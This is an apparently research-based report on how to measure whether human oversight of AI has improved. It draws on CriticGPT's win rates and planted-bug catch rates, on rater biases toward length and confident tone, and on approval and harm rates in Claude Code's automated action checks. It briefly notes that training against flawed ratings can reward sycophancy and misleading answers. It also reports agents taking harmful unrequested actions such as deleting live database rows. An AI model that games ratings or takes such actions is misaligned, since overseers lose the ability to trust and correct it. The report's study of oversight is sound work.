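# Measuring whether human oversight of AI has improved

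## What human oversight of AI is and what a measure of it must show

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective, on this account, if harms become less likely and less severe. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be overseen while in use by people with the competence and authority to stop them or override their output. Such people may be called judges, readers or raters, depending on the field, but this report calls them all overseers.

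Much of the checking happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers. Developers then train a second model to predict those ratings and adjust the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. When a rater misses an error, the training rewards similar bad answers. People also check AI output to evaluate systems. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems built on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

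Another form of oversight is approval, where a person signs off on an action before it takes effect. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence about the quality of oversight, since most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Even so, the result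 is consistent with the warning from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

Fatigue is a problem for human overseers, but researchers have turned to AI for help with checking mainly because the work is difficult to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI picks out a few suspect lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw. An AI that does this is called a critic, and the text it writes is a critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer code. Other researchers have two AIs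 debate in front of a human judge.

All of this help carries risk. A critic can invent a problem, and an overseer can over-rely on an assistant, which means believing it when it is wrong and so doing worse than they would have done unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments on oversight methods, concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know is right most of the time. Measurement is needed to tell whether a given form of help works.

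### Four things one could measure

Suppose a programmer reviews AI-written code with a critic's help. Researchers could study the critique, for instance by showing raters pairs of critiques and reporting how often they prefer one to the other (the win rate). They could count the errors found, or check how often the programmer's final decision to accept or reject the code is correct. They could also test whether a model trained on those decisions writes better code, or whether users suffer less harm.

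Success at one of these points does not guarantee success at the next. McAleese and colleagues describe two hypothetical critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes no false claims but raises only two minor quibbles. A careful rater could prefer either, so a win rate depends partly on how raters weigh finding serious bugs against avoiding false claims. A warning about a real bug also does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the programmer may dismiss it, or may accept it along with several false warnings and waste time on them.

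The last link matters most, but researchers test it least. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal evaluation would compare models trained by RLHF with and without critics assisting the raters. They judged this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better models. They also gave a reason to doubt this assumption. Critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which a model can learn.

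Harm can be measured directly, but this has its own problems. Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This measure is much closer to the purpose of oversight than any count of refused commands. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged and how the model graded them.

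### Ground truth and the four outcomes

Checking whether an overseer's verdict is correct requires ground truth, which is the right verdict on an output, established independently of that overseer. One way to get it is to plant an error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends something, such as a restaurant. In the flawed version of each task, the recommendation breaks exactly one of the customer's requirements. Another way is to rely on experts or answer keys. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, which still allows up to one label in ten to be wrong. The hardest questions may have no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods assume one person can judge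 each small piece of a problem correctly, but experts are likely to disagree about some pieces of difficult research questions.

Given ground truth, a yes-or-no check can end in four ways. The overseer flags a bad answer (a hit) or approves it (a miss). The overseer flags a good answer (a false alarm) or approves it (a correct approval). The usual summaries are ratios of these counts:

- catch rate, or recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
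- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct approvals)
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- accuracy = (hits + correct approvals) ÷ all answers

Critiques are usually scored claim by claim, so precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A critique has no natural count of correct approvals, because nobody can list every false complaint it could have included but didn't. Since accuracy depends on that count, studies of critics tend to report precision and recall instead, and accuracy appears mainly in studies of verdicts.

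For example, an overseer might review 1,000 answers, of which 50 are seriously wrong, and catch 80% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. That gives 40 hits, 10 misses, 95 false alarms and 855 correct approvals. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Accuracy is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. An overseer who accepted every answer without reading it would reach an accuracy of 95%, which is called the deference baseline.

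The overseer reduces the number of serious errors that get through from 50 to 10, so it would be odd to conclude that having the overseer is worse than having none. Accuracy is lower with the overseer because it treats a missed serious error and a needless flag as equally bad. If a miss instead counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors is 50*w* for approving everything and 10*w* + 95 for the overseer, so the overseer is worth having once *w* exceeds 95/40, or roughly 2.4. On plain accuracy, an overseer beats the deference baseline only when hits outnumber false alarms, meaning precision is above one half.

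### Rare errors and suspicious overseers

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are bad to begin with. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI agents, uses the standard formula, in which π is the base rate:

precision = (π × catch rate) ÷ (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

If the same overseer catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, precision is 89% when half the answers are bad, 30% when 5% are bad, and 4% when 0.5% are bad. Experimenters often make half their items faulty, as Chen and colleagues did, because real errors are too rare to study efficiently. Precision computed from such a set is almost useless for estimating precision in use. Studies in other fields often leave out precision in use too. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violence, criticizes major validation studies of pretrial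 risk scores for rarely reporting precision at the thresholds courts use.

The catch rate may also change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a person who catches 80% of errors in an experiment with many errors may catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Harmful approvals can also increase even when each review is more reliable, if the number of reviews grows enough. In an example from the same paper, AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

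Overseers also differ in how suspicious they are, so two who can tell good answers from bad equally well may still flag very different numbers of them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study people watching for faint signals, separates the two traits. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI output. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart good and bad answers look to the overseer. The criterion, c, is how bad an answer must look before the overseer flags it. If z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, then d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c is minus the average of the same two z values. The overseer in the example has a d′ of about 2.1. Below, two others with the same d′ but different criteria check the same 1,000 answers.

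| Overseer | Bad answers caught (of 50) | Good answers flagged (of 950) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 95.0% |
| Lenient | 21 | 10 | 68% | 96.1% |
| The example | 40 | 95 | 30% | 89.5% |
| Strict | 48 | 337 | 12% | 66.1% |

The lenient overseer has the best accuracy and precision but lets through 29 of the 50 serious errors. The strict overseer would look best if only the catch rate were reported, even though all three are equally good at telling correct work from errors.

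An overseer's catch rate can stay the same while it wrongly rejects more correct work. Chen and colleagues tested five language models as overseers and varied the length of the account of its own checking that the assistant attached to its recommendation. The catch rate stayed between 99% and 100% throughout, but in the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. People might react differently, perhaps in the opposite direction, but the catch rate alone would not show that change either. Designers can also trade one kind of error for the other on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, slower check of the actions the filter flagged cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, although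 that last figure comes from only 52 real cases.

Overall accuracy can also rise while overseers do worse on the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases they are there to handle. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters, some with AI help and some without. With one kind of help, in which the AI split a task into parts and filled in most of the answers, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions the AI model got wrong when answering alone, but rose by 11.5 points on those it got right. The model was right on about 63% of the questions, so the gain outweighed the loss. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of the change.

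### Goodhart's law

A measure that someone optimises against may stop tracking its target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Before any optimisation, the critiques that raters prefer may well be the ones that help them most. But every measure has errors, and training that searches for high scores will find outputs that score well because of those errors, as well as outputs that are better. McAleese and colleagues warn that optimising strongly against systematic flaws in human ratings could produce dangerous models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives misleading information and sycophancy as examples of what unreliable ratings can reward. A win rate that matched good verdicts among untrained critics may therefore not match them among critics trained to win, so researchers have to check it again with a test that played no part in the training.

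### Three questions for every case

A plain count of errors treats a security hole the same as a nitpick, a flaw that is real but too small to matter. A severity weight, such as the *w* above, corrects this, but somebody has to choose its value. In the worked example, anyone who sets *w* below 2.4 should prefer no overseer at all.

Other raters might give a different result, because part of any score depends on who did the rating. That part is the rater variance, and it can be large. The annotators for *PreAct-Bench*, who rated the conduct of AI agents from 0 to 5, reached an agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement also depends on the task. McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

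A convincing but wrong critique could win a preference vote among raters who cannot check its claims, and it could persuade an overseer to abandon a correct verdict. Anthropic hid a coding agent's own explanations from the automated check that approves its actions, so that they could not sway the check toward a bad decision, but human overseers usually read such explanations.

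## CriticGPT and the preference win rate

OpenAI published its CriticGPT experiment in June 2024. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good place to start because OpenAI based much of its case for AI critics on what people preferred, and it collected enough other data to check how good a measure that preference was.

### How contractors rated the critiques

McAleese and colleagues took programming questions and ChatGPT's answers from the data OpenAI used for RLHF. ChatGPT, CriticGPT and human contractors wrote critiques of these answers. The contractors worked either alone or from a CriticGPT draft, whose comments they could delete, edit or add to. They belonged to the pool that helped train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues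 considered them representative of people doing this work, but thought better reviewers probably exist.

Contractors from the same pool then did the rating. Each rater saw four critiques of one answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and never rated their own. For each critique they filled in a form with scales from 1 to 7:

- whether the critique pointed out a particular bug described on the form (the reference bug)
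- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the other critiques

Raters also had to explain their scores in writing. They were told to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, but the overall score remained subjective and was also meant to cover style and general usefulness. The win rates come from this overall score.

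Comparing critiques has an advantage over grading each one alone, because one rater's 5 may be another's 3 even when both would pick the same critique as the better one. McAleese and colleagues relied on the fact that people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods with 51 practicing lawyers, using legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either scored documents against a checklist written by experts or picked the better of two. The comparisons favored the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and the checklist scores did so 54.2% of the time. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, while checklist scoring took 4.7.

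A rater can also prefer one critique to another without a full list of the bugs in the program, which nobody will have for very hard tasks.

### From ratings to win rates and Elo scores

For the win rate, a critique with an overall score of 5 beats one with a 4, and a tie counts as half a win for each. To put several critics on one scale, McAleese and colleagues fitted Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets a rating R, and the ratings are chosen so that this formula fits the observed votes as closely as possible:

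P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate p:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted humans in 62.8% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. This win rate corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.628 ÷ 0.372), or about 91 points.

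The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the estimate. Most fields use 95% intervals, which are about 1.93 times as wide. The table converts the paper's intervals to 95%, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Comparison (naturally occurring bugs) | Win rate | Printed 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
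| CriticGPT against human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 | 58.4–67.2 | 91 |
| Human with CriticGPT against human | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 | 55.8–65.0 | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 | 56.7–68.7 | 90 |

Even the wider intervals stay above 50%, so the preferences are probably real. But they are less precise than they look in print. The first result is compatible with anything from about 59 to 125 Elo points. The true uncertainty could be even larger if a few raters supplied many of the votes, a problem the section on mammography discusses.

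Elo scores and win rates have no zero point. Raters scored each critique relative to the other three, so one of four useless critiques could still get a 7.

### What a 63% win rate can mean

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), opens by saying that people who get help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". It later explains that a second contractor preferred the assisted person's critique in about 60% of cases. The heise online article *CriticGPT* instead reported that people with the tool "perform 60 percent better".

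A win rate does not measure the size of an improvement. If raters split evenly on four programs out of five and all preferred the assisted critique on the fifth, the win rate would be 60%. A barely noticeable improvement on every program could produce the same figure.

The preference win rate also mixes the quality of the critic with the reliability of the raters. A critic that always writes the better critique would have a 63% win rate if raters recognized the better critique 63% of the time. A critic that writes the better critique in only 63% of cases would get the same win rate from perfect raters. Rater agreement can distinguish these cases, because two raters looking at the same pair would agree only about 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²) in the first case and always in the second. A win rate published without an agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret.

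McAleese and colleagues checked whether two raters agreed when they compared the same critiques. On low-rated code drawn directly from ChatGPT's training data, raters often disagreed about which critique was better overall. They agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and they were given a description of it. Of all the questions on the form, they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug. The description probably helped, but planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones, which may have made the better critique more obvious. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that inconsistent ratings were the reason. Agreement was also low among the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues, who sided with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time.

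The win rate depends heavily on the choice of programs. On code with planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a gap of over 240 Elo points, compared with 91 on code with natural bugs. A person had already caught the natural bugs, so they tended to be easier for other people to catch. The planted bugs were harder for people to find, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on such bugs. A developer could therefore report either a modest lead or a very large one for the same critic, depending on the test set. Part of the difference may reflect severity, since a critique presumably loses more votes for missing a serious bug than for missing a small one, but we can't tell from the win rate how many more.

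The results for assisted humans are harder to explain if the win rate is a good measure of oversight. Contractors working with CriticGPT beat unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time, 2.4 points below CriticGPT's own rate. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the two may be equally popular. But on the separate questions, the assisted contractors' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer nitpicks and fake problems. These win rates don't reflect that improvement, which an overseer would want.

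These votes don't measure whether an overseer reaches a better verdict with a preferred critique. McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing this in a side experiment on competition programming. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard problem, one that had passed the official tests and one that had failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The experiment used an early critic without the search step added later, and each solution had only one critique, even though finding solutions to such hard problems had taken many attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about the final CriticGPT, but the experiment shows that judgment accuracy could be tested directly.

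There is also a circularity in the comparison with humans. OpenAI trained CriticGPT by RLHF on contractors' overall ratings. The search step then used the reward model, which predicts those ratings, to help choose a critique from 28 candidates. Contractors from the same pool later judged the chosen critiques on the same kind of overall rating. The human critics had no comparable practice at earning high ratings. The section on training for human approval covers how such practice can affect an overseer's accuracy.

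### Length, style and confident tone

McAleese and colleagues warned that style affects preference rates, which may then overstate how good a model is. Length is a likely factor. In the part of their training data that contained both kinds of critique, the model-written ones averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the human-written ones 126. The search step also included a bonus for each extra passage the critique commented on. McAleese and colleagues named the shortness of the contractors' reviews as the main reason the contractors did worse than the models.

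A longer critique may deserve to win because it is more likely to mention the bug that matters, but it is also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Length cannot easily explain CriticGPT's win over ChatGPT, because CriticGPT wrote about two fewer comments per critique at the same search settings. OpenAI attributed that win partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

Yang and colleagues tested how much length matters. In their original pairs, the excellent document was longer than the weaker one 99.3% of the time. They kept each excellent document unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. The lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged the new ones. Across 300 comparisons, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

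To estimate the share due to length, they assumed that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, the two win rates are:

- before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not linked to length. L may not all be bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful legal analysis. Still, comparison beat the checklist in this study partly because the lawyers could often have found the intended winner by choosing the longer document.

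Studies of votes on public websites find smaller effects, and the effects vary. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. When the analysis adjusted only for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%, which would raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%, equivalent to 18 Elo points. Varied vocabulary had a somewhat larger effect, at 17%. The link with bold text was much weaker in votes cast after several exchanges than in votes cast after one, perhaps because users by then had more information to judge by. But users chose how long to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

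Experts seem to be less swayed by length in some cases. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for the general-purpose Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed SciArena votes and also controlled for citations and the amount of unique content in each answer. With those controls, a one-standard-deviation difference in length changed the win rate by −1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. There is evidently no standard discount for length to apply to CriticGPT's 63%.

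People may also like padding and lists less than their votes suggest. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that, in data used to train reward models, people chose the answer with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. They then had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists or jargon, while keeping the content as similar as possible. On these pairs, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices, averaging −0.12, while the correlation for reward models was +0.36. A plausible explanation is that people often pick answers with lists because those answers are better in other ways, and the reward model learns to give lists higher scores. A critic trained against such a model could write longer, more elaborate critiques that nobody wanted.

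A confident tone can also make raters less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured situation, and randomly varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the AI and their trust in it barely changed. The rates for each type of error suggest that these averages include explanations with no error, so part of the drop may be in false alarms. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had a clearer standard of truth because they carefully checked a sample of answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in answers written assertively, and perceived assertiveness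 had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings.

Raters can also mistake irrelevant references for evidence. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares AI systems that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The researchers voting in SciArena, by contrast, preferred citations that supported the text. A critique of code can likewise cite a library's documentation or a security principle that has nothing to do with the program, and a rater who does not know the library may give the critique credit for it.

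### Corrections and their limits

One response is to adjust the votes statistically. Style control adds the differences in length and formatting to the model behind the Elo scores:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Here β is the strength of each model, each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For CriticGPT, this adjustment would estimate how often its critiques would beat human critiques of the same length. But if its critiques are longer because they describe more real bugs, the adjusted win rate would understate their quality.

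In the French data, full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the new ranking was more accurate. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with an independent index of model capabilities, compared with 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after full adjustment. These differences were within the margin of error. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the site's data, similarly describes style bias as "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". Experiments that rewrite the same content in different styles give better evidence than adjusting the rankings afterwards, provided the rewriting doesn't change the content.

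Another response is to give raters a reference error, as OpenAI did. This makes the ratings more consistent and gives them a factual basis. However, somebody must already know about the error, so the method loses much of the advantage of not needing an answer key. It also does little to help raters judge the rest of the critique. A rater who knows about one bug can check whether the critique mentions it, but may be no better at judging an obscure claim about another line.

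The third option is to ask about each quality separately, as OpenAI's form did. Only the separate questions showed that assisted contractors invented fewer problems than CriticGPT. But raters do not judge each quality fully independently. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Similarly, a rater impressed by a critique's style might be less likely to mark its claims as fake.

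The wording of the questions also affects the scores. OpenAI asked on its form whether a critique had at least one fake problem, so a critique with one could get the same score as a critique with five. A long critique is more likely to have at least one than a short critique, even if each of its comments is just as reliable.

Evaluators still have to combine the separate scores to choose between a critic that finds more bugs and one that raises fewer false alarms.

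## CriticGPT and the rate of caught bugs

A simpler way to score a critic is to plant a bug in a program and check whether the critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues call this critique-bug inclusion, and they used the catch rate as their primary measure for most of the CriticGPT project.

### Planted flaws in summaries

OpenAI had tried planted errors two years earlier, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). It trained a model to criticize summaries by having it imitate critiques that people had written. Raters then received a passage of a few thousand tokens and a summary of what it said on one topic, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

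Raters with help listed about 50% more flaws, with the largest increase among minor ones. But this count can also rise because raters list flaws that aren't real. On summaries written by the model, raters found something to criticize 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it, and nobody knew how many of the extra criticisms were justified.

Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the critique that a careful reader ought to make. Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain of 18 points has an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 32. This is decent evidence that the model's critiques helped people find real flaws.

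The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' complaints were valid. Precision hardly changed, with 73% of complaints valid without help and 71% with it, while the number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Invalid complaints therefore rose too, from roughly 0.23 per summary to 0.39, so anyone who had to act on the complaints would have dealt with about 70% more false ones.

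### How contractors planted bugs

For CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also ran a critic on the altered program and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler to both the critics and the researchers.

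The check is lenient and mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in three is 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time therefore passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time.

The contractors screened many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT, so the bugs that remained were disproportionately ones these models tended to miss. Nobody screened them against human reviewers in the same way, so the comparison should make the AI critics look a little worse next to people than they were. Screening against ChatGPT could also exaggerate CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT.

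Edited code might also contain a giveaway, such as a change of style, that would let a model find the bug without understanding the program. To test this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests there was no easy giveaway.

The main argument for this measure is that raters agreed on it more than on anything else on the form. They only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same problem, which requires much less expertise than deciding whether an obscure claim about a library is true. Planting bugs also makes data collection efficient, because many ordinary answers contain no serious bug for a critic to find.

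By this measure, ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it, though they called the extrapolation naive. They found that the contractors sometimes did not know the Python library used in the program, and that some bugs were hard to spot.

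### The bugs missing from the test

The bugs that matter most for oversight are those that AI systems produce on their own and people fail to notice. Neither of OpenAI's test sets could contain many of them, because one used planted bugs that contractors had made up and the other used natural bugs that an earlier rater had already caught. The catch rate on either set therefore depends on its mixture of bugs, and a different mixture could give a very different rate.

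OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among them. Without the later search step, its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, although it caught more of the planted ones. Part of this gap was due to ChatGPT's much longer training, since CriticGPT did better than a version of ChatGPT with a more similar amount of training. CriticGPT had also become more cautious about what it reported. Even so, this is a fairly clear case of Goodhart's law, because developers who looked only at planted bugs would have seen steady improvement and no sign of the omissions.

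Planted bugs also tend to be easy to describe, because someone had to write a description of each one. McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not study bugs that are spread across many lines or hard to explain. They suggest that models could learn to plant errors more like the ones AI systems make naturally. That might make the mix of bugs in the test more realistic, but bugs that are hard to describe would still be hard to score.

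Scoring a critic against a list of known errors also gives it no credit for finding anything else. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) looked at 179 proposed changes to open-source projects, on which human reviewers had made 447 comments requesting specific improvements. Only 10% of those comments made a point that ChatGPT also made. About 40% of the additional issues ChatGPT raised were meaningful, but scoring it against the human comments alone would count them all as false alarms and make it look like a very poor reviewer. Similarly, a critic tested on a program with one planted bug gets no credit for reporting a real bug that was there before the contractor edited the code.

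### When the critic catches a bug and the reviewer does not

A critic can also catch bugs at a different rate from the people who use it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured how many planted issues 29 experienced developers caught. The 48 issues, spread across 12 small programs, ranged from logic bugs to documentation that did not match the code. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch. For others, they started from a ChatGPT review and could delete, change or add comments.

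Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for those who worked from scratch. But the median share of planted issues in the final review was 50% with or without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews alone had pointed out 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those issues and also found as many as they did when working from scratch, with only chance overlap between the two sets, their final reviews would have included about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58).

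The assisted reviewers seem to have searched less. Their comments stayed close to the lines ChatGPT had flagged, and their reviews together covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for the unassisted reviews. Similarly, contractors who worked from CriticGPT's drafts commonly deleted comments but less often added new ones.

Two outside developers also rated ChatGPT's additional issues as less severe than the planted ones, with averages of 1.6 and 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. Their agreement was modest, at 0.315 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one program, ChatGPT missed a bug that made a hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of base 16.

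The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition. In the regression, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's help on finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful gain. It does show that the number of issues reported can rise by half without any visible change in the number of planted issues found.

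A better critic would presumably help more. Tufano and colleagues simulated one by giving developers a review that listed every planted issue and presenting it as AI-written. Developers kept nearly all of it, so their catch rate was usually 100%. They had also kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's real comments. Someone who accepts most of what a critic reports will have a catch rate close to the critic's own, whether or not they can tell its good comments from its bad ones.

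### Longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more problems. To see why, suppose each comment in a critique has a 30% chance of naming the known bug and a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. Each added comment then raises both the chance that the critique catches the bug and the expected number of false claims.

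| Comments in the critique | Chance of catching the bug | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 36% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 94% | 83% |

The comments are equally reliable in all three rows. Real comments are not independent, and a critic's best comments would normally come first, so later ones would probably add less. But a developer can still raise the catch rate just by asking for more comments.

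OpenAI built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off without retraining the critic. It works as follows:

1. The system makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the program, and samples four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four drafts, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system makes the critic quote another passage in each surviving draft and again samples four continuations. It repeats the scoring and extension until there have been four rounds.
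4. From all 28 drafts (4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other three), the system picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

λ sets how much weight each additional comment gets in choosing a critique. When λ is low, a comment is kept only if it raises the critique's score from the reward model, while a high λ allows a longer critique to be chosen despite a lower score. OpenAI tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per CriticGPT critique. Most of the published results use the setting that averages four.

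Varying λ produces a curve with more comprehensive critiques at one end and fewer spurious claims at the other. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but it could not reduce their spurious claims to CriticGPT's lowest levels. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the curve, since they invented fewer problems without being noticeably less comprehensive. This is probably the paper's best evidence for keeping a person involved, and the catch rate alone would not show it.

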